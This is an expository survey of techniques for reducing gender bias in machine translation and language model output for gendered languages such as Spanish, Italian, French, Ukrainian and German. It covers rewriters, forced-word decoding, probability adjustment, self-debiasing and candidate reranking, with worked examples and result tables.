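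Adding articles and adjectives to the list creates a different mistake. The filter now writes *La nueva abogada está cansada y trabaja en la despacho pequeña*. The words about the lawyer agree, but *despacho*, "office", is a masculine noun and needs *el* and *pequeño*. The filter should have changed only the first *el* in the original sentence. Even a perfect swap would still have given the lawyer a gender without evidence for it.

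A full rewrite starts by identifying which words refer to a person. Here *el*, *nuevo* and *cansado* refer to the lawyer, the only person in the sentence. The noun *jurista*, "legal expert", has the same form for men and women, but its article would still mark gender, so the rewriter has to rebuild the phrase. One possibility is *Quien acaba de incorporarse al equipo jurídico siente cansancio y trabaja en el despacho pequeño*, roughly "Whoever has just joined the legal team feels tired and works in the small office".

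The new sentence is grammatical and neutral, but it is stiffer, has fifteen words instead of eleven, and omits the fact that the person is a lawyer. It still has seven masculine words, counting the *el* in *al*, so a filter that counted masculine words would show no improvement, even though all seven now refer to things or to the team as a whole.

Some sentences need even more rewriting. Piergentili and colleagues give the Italian example *Tutti i senatori sono stati informati* ("All the senators have been informed"), in which every word except *sono* is masculine. Their neutral version, *Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione* ("Every member of the Senate has received the information"), keeps none of the original words.

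### Judging phrases instead of words

Measuring neutral wording raises the same detection problem. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) deals with it by judging phrases. Its test set, mGeNTE, pairs English sentences from European Parliament debates with translations into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Of the 1,500 sentences for each language, half contain a gender cue such as *he* or *Mrs*, and half leave the person's gender open and so call for a neutral translation.

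The judge is GPT-4o, working from a detailed prompt. It first extracts every phrase about a person and labels it masculine, feminine or neutral, under an instruction to consider "only the social gender conveyed by the phrases, not grammatical gender". It then checks each masculine or feminine phrase against the English, ignoring proper names, and labels the whole sentence correctly gendered, wrongly gendered or neutral. A sentence with even one gendered phrase can't be labelled neutral. For the English "pensioners", the Italian *i pensionati* is masculine and wrong, while *le persone pensionate* is neutral despite its feminine endings.

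To check the judge, native speakers labelled 1,000 model translations as gendered or neutral. GPT-4o agreed with them in 92 per cent of cases and had a macro F1 of 0.87. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's uses of a label that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so mistakes on the rarer label count more than they do in accuracy. The table gives the judge's scores by language and two counts from the test set that show how much a rewriter would have to change.

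| Language | Different gendered words for people in 1,500 sentences | Such words per sentence without a cue | Judge's accuracy | Judge's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 802 | 2.9 | 92% | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 644 | 2.6 | 96% | 0.94 |
| German | 613 | 1.8 | 89% | 0.85 |
| Greek | 743 | 2.3 | 89% | 0.80 |

In German and Greek, the judge is wrong about one translation in nine, so small differences between models in those languages mean little. The word counts show that a 35-word list would fall far short, even for the formal speech of one parliament.

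Savoldi and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 72 billion weights. Each had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The models were good at labelling, with macro F1 between 0.83 and 0.94 across the four languages, and they consistently got the gender right when the English contained a cue. They produced correct neutral translations much less often, with the most success in German and Spanish and the least in Italian and Greek. Even among sentences a model had labelled neutral, often fewer than half of its translations were neutral. The exceptions were Qwen 2.5 72B in Spanish and German and Phi 4 in German.

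*Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports human evaluations of Italian translations. Without guidance, DeepL, Amazon Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4 gave neutral or partly neutral translations for about 3 per cent of the sentences that called for neutral wording. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave fully neutral translations for 65 to 70 per cent and partly neutral ones for about another 15 per cent.

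Recognizing that a sentence needs neutral wording and producing that wording thus appear to be separate abilities. Savoldi and colleagues also traced which parts of the prompt influenced Qwen's output, and found that the label "neutral" had about as much influence on gendered translations as on neutral ones. A constraint that only flags a sentence for neutral treatment therefore gives such a model information it mostly already has.

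### A French rewriter with a dictionary

A program can also get its neutral wording from a dictionary. *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) uses French collective nouns such as *lectorat*, "readership", whose grammatical gender stays the same whatever the gender of the readers. Its dictionary pairs 315 of these nouns with the masculine plurals they can replace. More than half refer to the speakers of a language, such as *anglophonie*.

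The program finds a listed plural, works out which other words depend on it, substitutes the collective noun and changes those words to agree with it. *Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal*, "Avid readers fund the newspaper", becomes *Le lectorat assidu finance le journal*. The article, adjective and verb change because *lectorat*, "readership", is singular, but *le journal* has to stay as it is.

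The repair step causes most of the trouble. A standard grammatical parser found 71 per cent of the words that needed changing, but only about one in ten of the words it picked needed changing, for an F1 of 0.18. Hand-written rules raised the F1 to 0.80. The program then changed the endings and got about 75 per cent of them right.

Doyen and Todirascu compared several rewriters on 500 sentences that they had neutralised by hand. Their main measure was word error rate:

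WER = (S + D + I) / N

The error rate is the number of words someone would have to substitute, delete or insert to turn the output into the hand-written version, divided by the number of words in that version. The original masculine sentences had an error rate of 12.5 per cent, and the rule-based program reduced it to about 4 per cent. Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model from 2024, reached 4.5 per cent when its prompt specified which collective noun to use. When the prompt didn't specify the noun, the error rate was 12.3 per cent, barely better than leaving the text unchanged.

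That last figure is partly unfair to Claude, since the measure penalises good neutral wording that differs from the reference. When Savoldi and colleagues had three professional translators neutralise the same sentences, they produced identical versions in only 9 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the language. But Claude also made real mistakes, and an automatic analysis attributed 238 errors of meaning to the version without the dictionary. In one, a king's debt *aux marchands*, "to the merchants", became a debt *au négoce*, "to the trade".

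The rule-based program made 169 grammatical errors, such as leaving the plural verb *veulent*, "want", after the singular *actorat*, "group of actors". Asking Claude to correct the program's output worsened the score to 10.1 per cent. In one sentence, Claude wrote *les rebelles cachés*, "the hidden rebels", where the reference has *la rébellion cachée*, "the hidden rebellion". A model without a firm instruction to keep the neutral noun can reintroduce the masculine while correcting the grammar.

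The method covers only groups, and everyday French uses few of these nouns.

### Rewriting Italian with a language model

Piergentili and colleagues used language models for the whole task. They gave eleven models eight examples each, then asked them to neutralise 750 Italian sentences from mGeNTE that use gendered forms although the English versions give no reason to. An automatic judge decided whether each result was neutral, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in two texts, measured how much of the meaning remained. They needed both measures because a model could preserve the meaning perfectly by changing nothing.

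Rewrites by professional translators provided a benchmark for BERTScore, averaging 0.933. The lower limit of normal human performance was set one standard deviation (0.055) below that, at 0.879. GPT-4.1 did best, neutralising 89 per cent of the sentences with a BERTScore of 0.932. Almost all the other models also preserved meaning well enough to score above the limit, but they neutralised far fewer sentences, and the smaller Qwen3 models seem to have left most of the text unchanged.

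Training on Italian was not enough for models to do the restructuring that neutral Italian requires. The three models built or adapted for Italian generally failed to neutralise the sentences and altered them most. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) similarly reports that a model's size mattered more than Italian training, and that Minerva-7B, trained from scratch in Italian, mostly kept the masculine.

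Developers can also train a small model to rewrite another model's output, leaving the other model unchanged. Piergentili and colleagues tried this with six models and 162,778 artificial sentence pairs. Four of the six then neutralised more sentences than the best open model had from examples alone, but they also added unrelated content. Training on only the half of the pairs with the closest meanings kept BERTScore in the human range, but neutrality improved much less and two models got worse, because the models had learned to preserve the input too closely.

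A good average BERTScore can hide important changes of meaning. In a manual evaluation of GPT-4's neutral translations in Piergentili's thesis, just over 60 per cent of the translations from the best set-ups were acceptable and another 20 to 30 per cent were borderline. "Rapporteur" became *chi ha redatto la relazione*, "who wrote the report", although a rapporteur presents a report and may not have written it. "Three actors in this field", meaning key players, became "three people". "Journalists" became *persone che lavorano nel giornalismo*, which uses five words instead of one and could include people who aren't journalists. The evaluators almost always agreed on whether a translation was neutral, but only moderately on whether it was acceptable, so any single figure for quality depends on who is judging.

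New inclusive forms avoid most of the extra length, since a rewriter changes only the endings. But they bring back the problem of telling people from things. A model that has learned to write *direttor\** for a director of any gender may also write *dipartiment\** for a department or *tavol\** for a table. Piergentili measures this as

Mis-generation = (new forms found − correct new forms) / (words that should have one)

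In an illustrative sentence about a department chair hiring professors, four words should have a new form. A translation that gets all four right but also wrongly writes *dipartiment\** has a mis-generation score of (5 − 4) / 4, or 0.25. It would get a perfect score on a measure that checked only the words about people.

### Correcting gender in Ukrainian translations

The rewriters described so far remove gender that the text doesn't support. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) built one mainly to restore gender that the translation has lost. Either OPUS-MT or mBART first translates the English into Ukrainian. Lapa, a language model adapted to Ukrainian, then receives the translation and the gender of the English source, and is told to put the occupation in that gender and keep the sentence structure. If "My mother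 is a doctor" comes out with the masculine *likar*, Lapa should change it to *likarka*. Because the researchers supply the gender, the test covers replacement and repair but not detection.

The test sentences combined 81 occupations with ten templates. After correction, gender accuracy rose from 76.4 to 84.6 per cent for OPUS-MT and from 81.8 to 86.9 per cent for mBART. BLEU, which measures word sequences shared with the reference translations, rose from 42.3 to 47.2 for OPUS-MT and from 48.7 to 63.9 for mBART, while COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, stayed at about 86. Correction therefore did not visibly reduce fluency, though the sentences were very short.

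The overall accuracy figures are hard to interpret because Ivanovs and colleagues' main measure counts only masculine translations as correct when a sentence has no gender cue, since Ukrainian treats the masculine as the default. Six of the ten templates have no cue, two are about Tom and two are about Anne. A program that made everyone masculine would therefore score 80 per cent, more than OPUS-MT did before correction. The results for individual templates are more informative. The table gives the percentage of translations counted as correct, before and after Lapa's correction.

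| English sentence | OPUS-MT | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Anne is a [job] | 13.6 → 79.0 | 42.0 → 82.7 |
| Anne is an experienced [job] | 37.0 → 58.0 | 58.0 → 70.4 |
| Tom is a [job] | 91.4 → 93.8 | 91.4 → 95.1 |
| The [job] called me today (masculine counted as correct) | 88.9 → 82.7 | 91.4 → 85.2 |

Correction made the translations about Anne much more accurate, but they remained far less accurate than those about Tom. In jobs stereotyped as male, her gender was right in only 53 per cent of the corrected OPUS-MT sentences and 63 per cent of the mBART ones. Some of the failures were partial, with a feminine adjective next to a masculine job title. For "The [job] called me today", accuracy fell because fewer translations were masculine, a change that someone trying to reduce the masculine default might welcome. The pipeline is evidence that a second model can correct the gender of a known woman,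 but it provides little evidence about whether one can produce fair wording for a person of unknown gender.

### Forcing a chosen word into the output

A program can require a particular word while the model is still writing, instead of correcting the finished text. This method, called forced-word decoding, searches possible continuations and accepts only an output that contains the required word. Translators use it for technical terms, and it could also enforce a fairness constraint by requiring *abogada* or a neutral noun.

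Because the program enforces an exact string of letters, specifying a noun's dictionary form gives the right gender but often the wrong case. A Ukrainian noun can have fourteen forms, for seven grammatical cases in the singular and plural, and a job title with masculine and feminine versions has two such sets.

Jon, Aires and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages*, forced official European Union terms into translations into Czech, which has seven cases as well as grammatical gender, and compared the results with reference translations. When the reference used a term's dictionary form, the output contained that exact form 97.1 per cent of the time, and forcing it barely lowered the BLEU score, from 36.4 to 35.7. When the reference used another form, the output contained the term in some form 94.7 per cent of the time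 but in the reference's form only 26.0 per cent of the time, and BLEU fell from 36.4 to 30.6. The terms did not concern people's gender, but a forced job title would face the same problem, and the adjectives and verbs around it would also have to match its gender.

Their remedy was to add the word's dictionary form to the input and train the model to inflect it to fit the sentence. In a sample of 100 outputs that an automatic check had flagged as wrong, a model trained to copy exact forms had made 46 inflection errors. A similar sample from the model trained with dictionary forms contained no inflection errors, and 92 of its 100 flagged outputs were correct translations that differed from the reference. This remedy requires training, so it isn't available to someone who can only act on a finished model's output.

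## Changing word probabilities during generation

Forced-word decoding requires one word in the output and lets the model choose the rest. A weaker constraint makes some words more likely and others less likely at each generation step. The simplest aim is to make masculine and feminine words equally likely.

### Balancing the lawyer sentence

If a constraint set each of the four gendered words in *El nuevo abogado está cansado* to 50/50 independently, all sixteen combinations would be equally likely. Only the all-masculine and all-feminine combinations agree in gender, so seven in eight translations would be ungrammatical.

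A workable method has to adjust the probabilities at the first gendered word and make no further changes after it. The invented model described earlier gives *El* a probability of 0.8 and *La* 0.2. Adding ln 4, about 1.39, to the score for *La* multiplies its weight by four, which makes the two articles equally likely. The model then makes the later words match. Manna and colleagues similarly treat the article as the point where the gender is settled, and measure the model's choice of gender by the articles' probabilities.

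The first word to show gender varies between languages and even between sentences. In the French *l'avocat* and *l'avocate*, the article is the same and only the noun differs. Hindi has no articles, and *vakīl*, "lawyer", can be a man or a woman, so the verb shows the gender in *vakīl sotā hai* and *vakīl sotī hai*, "the lawyer sleeps". Models also split some words into several tokens. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) found that its system kept the Spanish *maestro*, "teacher", as one token but split the rarer feminine into *maes* and *tra*. A rule meant to favour *maestra* would have to raise the probability of *maes*, which can also begin other words.

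When the text reveals the person's gender, adding a fixed amount is safer than resetting the articles to 50/50 because it keeps the effect of the cue. If the lawyer is Ana and the model gives *La* a probability of 0.95, adding ln 4 raises the odds of *La* from 19 to 1 to 76 to 1. If the lawyer is a man and the odds of *El* are 99 to 1, the same addition lowers them to about 25 to 1, which reduces the probability of *El* from 99 to 96 per cent. But one fixed amount can't balance every job. If the model favours the masculine by 99 to 1 for a mechanic by default, it will still favour it by about 25 to 1 after the addition. If it already favours the feminine for a receptionist, the addition will increase the imbalance.

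### Comparing a prompt with its gender-swapped version

Some methods calculate the adjustment for each word from the model's own behaviour. Banerjee, Java and colleagues (2023), in *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models*, compare a prompt such as "The woman at the hospital works as a" with the same prompt about a man. Their method, CAFIE, reduces the probability of words that are likelier after "woman" and raises that of words that are likelier after "man". With one swapped prompt, it multiplies each word's probability by

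W(w) = 1 + tanh(−λΔ(w)), where Δ(w) = P(w | original prompt) − P(w | swapped prompt)

The function tanh keeps W between 0 and 2, and λ sets the strength. The method then mixes the result with the original probabilities so that the text stays relevant to the prompt. It takes the words to swap from lists. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on English benchmarks with GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of models.

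In English, a difference in word probabilities between the two prompts mostly reflects a stereotype, since "doctor" and "nurse" are grammatical after either. In Spanish, it also reflects gender agreement. Suppose that after *La mujer del hospital trabaja como*, a model gives *enfermera* ("nurse") a probability of 0.40, *médica* ("doctor") 0.05 and the masculine *médico* 0.02. After the version about a man, it gives *médico* 0.30 and the feminine words almost zero. With λ set to 10 for illustration, the multiplier nearly eliminates *enfermera*, but it also cuts *médica* to 0.027 and raises *médico* to 0.040. The adjustment weakens the stereotype but makes the masculine title more likely than the feminine one for a female doctor. Mixing in the original probabilities would reduce both effects.

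### Self-debiasing

Self-debiasing needs no word lists. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, compute the next-word probabilities twice, once for the text so far and once with a prompt in front of it, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". A word that becomes likelier after this prompt is suspect, and the method reduces its probability:

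Δ(w) = P(w | text) − P(w | prompt + text)

new P(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(λΔ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0, and ∝ P(w) otherwise

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. In their experiments, the multiplier never falls below 0.01.

Suppose the next word must be a Spanish article. *El* has a probability of 0.90 and *la* 0.10, and the biased prompt changes these to 0.95 and 0.05. For *el*, Δ is −0.05. With λ = 50, the multiplier for *el* is exp(−2.5), or about 0.082, which reduces its weight from 0.90 to 0.074. The weight of *la* stays at 0.10. After rescaling, *el* has a probability of about 0.42 and *la* 0.58.

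The method's effect depends on how the prompt changes the probabilities. If the prompt leaves them unchanged, Δ is zero and the method has no effect. The prompt can also move them in the wrong direction. Sexist writing is often about women, so the prompt might raise *la* from 0.10 to 0.15. The method would then penalise the feminine article and increase the masculine share from 90 to 99 per cent.

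A strong default limits the method even when the prompt works as intended, because a word's probability can rise by at most 0.01 if it is already 0.99. The table shows the best possible outcome with λ = 50 and only two articles to choose from.

| Masculine article before | Largest possible rise after the biased prompt | Masculine article after self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
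| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Doubling λ to 100 would lower the 0.98 probability only to 0.97. Self-debiasing can therefore overcorrect a moderate masculine default but barely change a near-certain one, like the one for "mechanic" in Spanish in the study by Staliūnaitė and colleagues.

Schick and colleagues decided against using a prompt that announces unbiased text, because language models of the time often handled negation incorrectly and because saying that a text isn't racist already suggests that it has something to do with race.

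The method worked fairly well in English. With prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, produced six kinds of undesirable content in an average of 39.4 per cent of its continuations. Self-debiasing with λ = 50 reduced this to 20.8 per cent and made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The six kinds did not include gender bias, which the researchers tested with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. A model without bias would favour the stereotyped sentence in 50 per cent of pairs. On the gender pairs, self-debiasing lowered this share from 58.0 to 51.9 per cent for BERT-base and from 58.4 to 54.2 per cent for RoBERTa-large. Both are masked models, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides and don't write continuous text.

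### Self-debiasing in Indian languages

Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, extended the method beyond English, testing three small multilingual masked models (XLM-R, IndicBERT and mBERT) in English and six Indian languages. Their measure, DisCo, uses fourteen templates such as "[name] likes to [blank]". The model fills the blank for men's and women's names, and a statistical test identifies words that the model associates with one gender. The score is the share of fills with such an association, from 0 for no bias to 1 for complete bias.

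Native speakers corrected machine translations of the templates. Hindi verbs agree with the subject in gender, so the researchers made a masculine and a feminine version of each template. They set λ to 50 and tried the biased prompt in English and in the language of the test. Each cell below gives the score before self-debiasing, then with the English prompt, then with the translated prompt.

| Language | Masculine and feminine classes? | XLM-R | IndicBERT | mBERT |
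|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | No, pronouns only | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Bengali | No | 0.94 → 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.93 → 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.93 → 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Hindi | Yes | 0.83 → 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.79 → 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.87 → 0.90 / 0.86 |
| Punjabi | Yes | 0.92 → 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.72 → 0.87 / 0.81 |
| Tamil | Yes | 0.94 → 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.86 → 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.79 → 0.94 / 0.92 |
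| Gujarati | Yes | 0.86 → 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.84 → 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Marathi | Yes | 0.86 → 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.76 → 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.89 / 0.82 |
| Average without English | | 0.89 → 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.83 → 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.81 → 0.91 / 0.88 |

Self-debiasing increased the average bias in all three models, whereas further training on gender-swapped sentences mostly reduced it. Translating the self-debiasing prompt made little difference in XLM-R and IndicBERT but made the increase in bias somewhat smaller in mBERT.

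Grammatical gender doesn't explain the failure. If masculine and feminine classes were the obstacle, the method should have worked in English and Bengali, which lack them, but English scores got worse in two models and didn't improve in the third. Bengali's score barely changed in XLM-R, but this doesn't show that languages without gender are safer. The score was already 0.94, close to the maximum, and Tamil, which has gender, started at the same score and also barely changed. In IndicBERT and mBERT, where Bengali started only slightly lower, its score got worse.

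DisCo was also not designed to separate bias from grammatical agreement. If the blank in a Hindi sentence calls for an adjective, a model with perfect grammar will use different forms for men and women, and the test could count that difference as an association with gender. This can't explain the high scores in Bengali, but it makes comparisons between languages unreliable. The test doesn't check whether the filled-in sentences are grammatical, either.

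Results on a second measure, Multilingual Bias Evaluation (MBE), suggest that the important difference is between single-language and multilingual models. MBE is how often a model gives a sentence with masculine words a higher probability than one with feminine words. By this measure, self-debiasing substantially reduced bias in most of the single-language models that Vashishtha and colleagues tested. The exceptions were Russian and Spanish. Both are gendered, but so are German, Arabic and Portuguese, where self-debiasing worked. In the multilingual XLM-R, bias again tended to rise. Schick and colleagues' English results fit this pattern, since they came from models built for English.

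Vashishtha and colleagues do not settle the cause. A small model covering many languages may recognise biased text too poorly for the prompt to change the probabilities of the right words. Schick and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 was no better than chance at detecting undesirable content in text, while GPT2-XL was right 73 per cent of the time. Size can't be the whole explanation, since several of the single-language models that improved were smaller than XLM-R.

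### A conflicting result in German and Spanish

A newer test of the same method partly contradicts the first. In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) translated CrowS-Pairs into German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and applied self-debiasing to XLM-R and mBERT. They report bias as the distance from the ideal 50 per cent, so lower is better. In XLM-R, the original method reduced gender bias from 7.35 to 4.74 in German and from 8.60 to 0.60 in Spanish, but increased it from 8.33 to 10.00 in Chinese, which has no masculine and feminine noun classes. With translated prompts, bias fell further in German, to 2.11, but rose further in Chinese, to 11.67.

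This is the opposite of what a grammatical explanation would predict, but Japanese, which also lacks grammatical gender, improved in XLM-R with both versions. Results also depend on the measure: when Liang and colleagues used MBE on the same model, self-debiasing performed poorly in Spanish and gave unstable results in German. Machine translation may also have spoiled some sentence pairs, a problem Gamboa and colleagues describe. Because the two measures give conflicting results for the same model in Spanish, the drop there is weak evidence that the method works in that language.

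### Steering with gender-specific language models

The best results in gendered languages come from a different kind of system and an easier task. Fucci and colleagues worked on direct speech translation, in which a model turns English speech into text in another language without first transcribing it. When a woman says "I'm new here", the Spanish should be *soy nueva*, but such systems often write the masculine *nuevo*. Their method chooses the translation y with the highest value of

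log P_base(y | speech) − β₁ log P_internal(y) + β₂ log P_external(y)

P_base is the translation model's own probability. P_internal estimates the patterns that model learned from written text, including a tendency toward masculine forms, and the method subtracts part of P_internal. P_external comes from a separate language model trained on sentences in which the speaker is clearly a woman, or clearly a man. The weights β₁ and β₂ balance correct gender against overall translation quality.

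Of the words about the speaker that should have been feminine, the share translated with the right gender rose from 45.7 to 76.7 per cent in Spanish, from 52.0 to 79.2 in French and from 49.5 to 74.9 in Italian. Accuracy on masculine words also rose, by 8 to 12 percentage points. Overall quality, measured by BLEU, stayed the same in French and fell from 34.8 to 34.4 in Spanish, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gains in gender accuracy matched those from retraining the translation model for each gender. The method also partly overrode the model's tendency to infer gender from the speaker's voice. When the researchers required feminine forms for male-sounding voices, accuracy rose from 26.1 to 58.1 per cent.

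This method suits gendered languages because the external model has learned from whole sentences. It raises the probability of *nueva* in the right place and of the words that agree with it, so nobody has to specify where the first gendered word will come. However, the method works only if someone tells the system the speaker's gender. It also slowed translation by about 40 per cent in an implementation that the researchers had not optimised.

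Such a correction is still needed. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a later study of the same three target languages, reports that one type of speech translation model got 39 to 50 per cent of feminine forms right, compared with 73 to 77 per cent of masculine ones.

### General-purpose models in 2025 and 2026

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to adjust the word probabilities of a general-purpose generative model in a gendered language and then check both bias and grammatical agreement. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) selects words during generation to suit the Indian context, but it targets caste and religion.

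In English, adjusting probabilities can have a large effect on newer models. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (Xia, 2025) compared the scores for each next word with and without a passage that encourages a stereotype, then penalised the words whose scores the passage had raised. Llama-3.1-8B's stereotyped answers on one benchmark fell from 61 to 23 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 63 to 19. The models only had to pick answer A, B or C, so these results don't show whether the adjustment would make full sentences ungrammatical.

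The closest thing to a test of this approach in a gendered language is *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026), which includes Urdu, where verbs and many adjectives agree in gender. Its method doesn't change the probabilities, but it also intervenes as each word is generated. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each proposed word from 0 to 1 for fairness and fluency. If the fairness score is too low, GPT-4o-mini outputs an explanation of the problem and the first model generates another word.

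On 100 fill-in-the-blank prompts per language, the method raised the average fairness score of four models by 0.34 to 0.39 in English and by 0.25 to 0.30 in Urdu. The Urdu scores started higher, so they had less room to rise. In three of the models, the method closed a similar share of the gap to a perfect score in both languages, between 71 and 82 per cent. In the fourth, the small Llama 3.2, it closed 82 per cent of the gap in English and 61 per cent in Urdu.

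These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about grammatical gender. The prompts cover eight kinds of bias, so only a fraction concern gender, and each answer is a single word. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge and also one of the four models tested. No human checked its scores, and a high fluency score does not show that grammatical agreement is correct.

Raheem also tried the method on continuous text, but only in English. One prompt begins "The new lead surgeon walked into the operating room" and ends as the nurses look to the surgeon. GPT-4o-mini continued with "him", which the judge scored 0.30 for fairness. After the intervention, it wrote "her" and scored 1.00, although nothing in the prompt indicates that the surgeon is a woman. In Spanish, the same prompt would have to begin *El nuevo cirujano* or *La nueva cirujana*. The prompt's writer would already have chosen the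 surgeon's gender, and a method that changes only the words the model generates could not change that choice.

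## Generating several candidates and choosing among them

A program that chooses among finished candidates can only help if the list includes one with the right gender. That depends on how strong the masculine default is. If a model writes the masculine with probability p and the program draws n translations at random, the chance that at least one is feminine is

1 − pⁿ

In the invented lawyer example, each draw has a 20 per cent chance of being feminine, so eight draws include at least one feminine version 83 per cent of the time. If the chance per draw is 1 per cent, eight draws include one only 8 per cent of the time, and fifty draws only about 40 per cent of the time. In the study by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, even 128 draws produced no feminine version for the Spanish mechanic of unknown gender.

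Translation systems usually build the list of candidates by beam search instead of random draws. Beam search extends several partial translations in parallel and, after each word, keeps only the most probable ones, for example the best four. This can reduce variety further, because the search may discard a feminine translation at the first word if it begins with an improbable *La*.

### Building the missing versions

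Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, dealt with this by constructing the missing versions. They trained their own small translation models, so the absolute scores are out of date. The experiment is still useful because it separates the effect of improving the list of candidates from that of choosing better among them.

Take the sentence "The new lawyer is tired because she works at night". The method has four steps:

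1. The model translates the sentence by ordinary beam search. Suppose the most probable result is *El nuevo abogado está cansado porque trabaja de noche*.
2. A program looks up each word in a table of gender forms and adds the alternatives, such as *la* for *el* and *abogada* for *abogado*. For this sentence, that gives sixteen combinations.
3. The same model runs a second beam search but may only produce one of these sixteen. Nothing except gender can change, and the model gives little probability to mixtures such as *El nuevo abogada*, so the versions that agree throughout should come out on top.
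4. The chooser finds the pronoun *she*, works out that it refers to the lawyer, and locates the Spanish words that translate "the lawyer". It then scores each candidate y:

score(y) = number of words in y that translate the person and have the pronoun's gender

The highest score wins, and the model's own probability breaks ties. Here the chooser picks the version with *La nueva abogada*.

One of the researchers' German examples shows how the second search helps. The English is "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend". All four candidates from ordinary beam search translate "the broker" as the masculine *der Makler*. They differ in the word for the client and in the pronoun, and one of them makes the client a woman. The restricted search added a version with *die Maklerin*, which the chooser selected.

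The table gives the percentage of WinoMT sentences in which the occupation had the right gender. In the rows marked "matching gender", the chooser received the person's gender from the test's own labels.

| Candidates | Search | Choice | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ordinary | Most probable | 60.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| 4 | Restricted | Most probable | 59.1 | 48.3 | 47.4 |
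| 4 | Ordinary | Matching gender | 66.5 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| 4 | Restricted | Matching gender | 77.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| 20 | Ordinary | Most probable | 59.0 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| 20 | Restricted | Most probable | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| 20 | Ordinary | Matching gender | 74.3 | 63.5 | 59.3 |
| 20 | Restricted | Matching gender | 84.2 | 66.3 | 65.3 |

Restricting the search did almost nothing on its own, because even if the list now included the feminine version, the program still took the most probable candidate, which was usually the original translation. Choosing by gender helped in every language, most of all with the restricted search and twenty candidates. F1 rose more for feminine sentences than for masculine ones. The gap between them shrank from 38.4 to 8.1 points in Spanish and from 21.1 to 4.9 in Hebrew. In German it went from 18.6 points in favour of masculine sentences to 3.6 in favour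 of feminine ones.

The method works without labels. When a separate language model inferred from the English whom the pronoun referred to, accuracy with twenty candidates fell by only two to three points. BLEU on ordinary text hardly changed.

These scores do not show that whole sentences agreed, because WinoMT checks only the occupation. Some candidates on the researchers' lists were ungrammatical. One contains *eine ausgezeichnete Service*, "an excellent service", which puts feminine forms before a masculine noun. This happened because the table of gender forms also includes alternatives for words about things.

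### Why German gained most

With both parts of the method and twenty candidates, accuracy rose over the ordinary four-candidate translation by 24 points in German and by about 18 in Spanish and Hebrew. All three languages have masculine and feminine genders, so having grammatical gender can't by itself explain the difference. Much of the difference comes from the restricted search, which, with twenty candidates, added 10 points in German to what choosing alone had achieved, 6 in Hebrew and 3 in Spanish.

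Differences in training text are a likely cause. The German model was trained on news and web pages, the Spanish one on United Nations documents, and the Hebrew one on a much smaller collection. A model gives a low probability to a feminine job title that was rare in its training text, so other variants may fill the twenty places on the list.

Another experiment supports this explanation for Spanish. The researchers applied the chooser to the output of models with some extra training on sentences about men and women in various jobs. Spanish accuracy was 73.9 per cent, compared with 63.5 without the extra training. German improved only from 81.8 to 83.6 per cent, and Hebrew stayed at about 63. In Spanish, then, the model's original candidates had been limiting the chooser's accuracy. Hebrew may have had a different limit, since the researchers identified its gendered forms with fixed rules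 instead of a full grammatical analyser. Saunders and colleagues did not separate these causes, and each language had its own training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of grammar.

### When the source gives no gender

The chooser scores candidates by matching gender, but "The new lawyer is tired" has no pronoun to indicate one. Every candidate therefore scores zero, and the tie-break selects the most probable, which is again masculine, even though the restricted search may well have put *La nueva abogada* on the list.

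Such sentences are common in real collections of text, and *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) argues that researchers have studied them far too little. Sometimes the missing information is available elsewhere. Saunders and colleagues give an example from a news report, in which Vallejo seems to have narrowly beaten Calderon, "who had led polls before election day". The sentence has no gendered pronoun, but earlier sentences refer to Calderon in the feminine. Given that fact, the chooser picks the German candidate in which "who" is *die* instead of *der*.

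The target can also be a new inclusive form, if the list contains one. For 1,826 WinoMT sentences with *they*, the researchers added one German translation with placeholders for such forms to each list of masculine candidates. The chooser picked that translation in 92 per cent of cases. This tests only the choice, because the researchers supplied the right answer.
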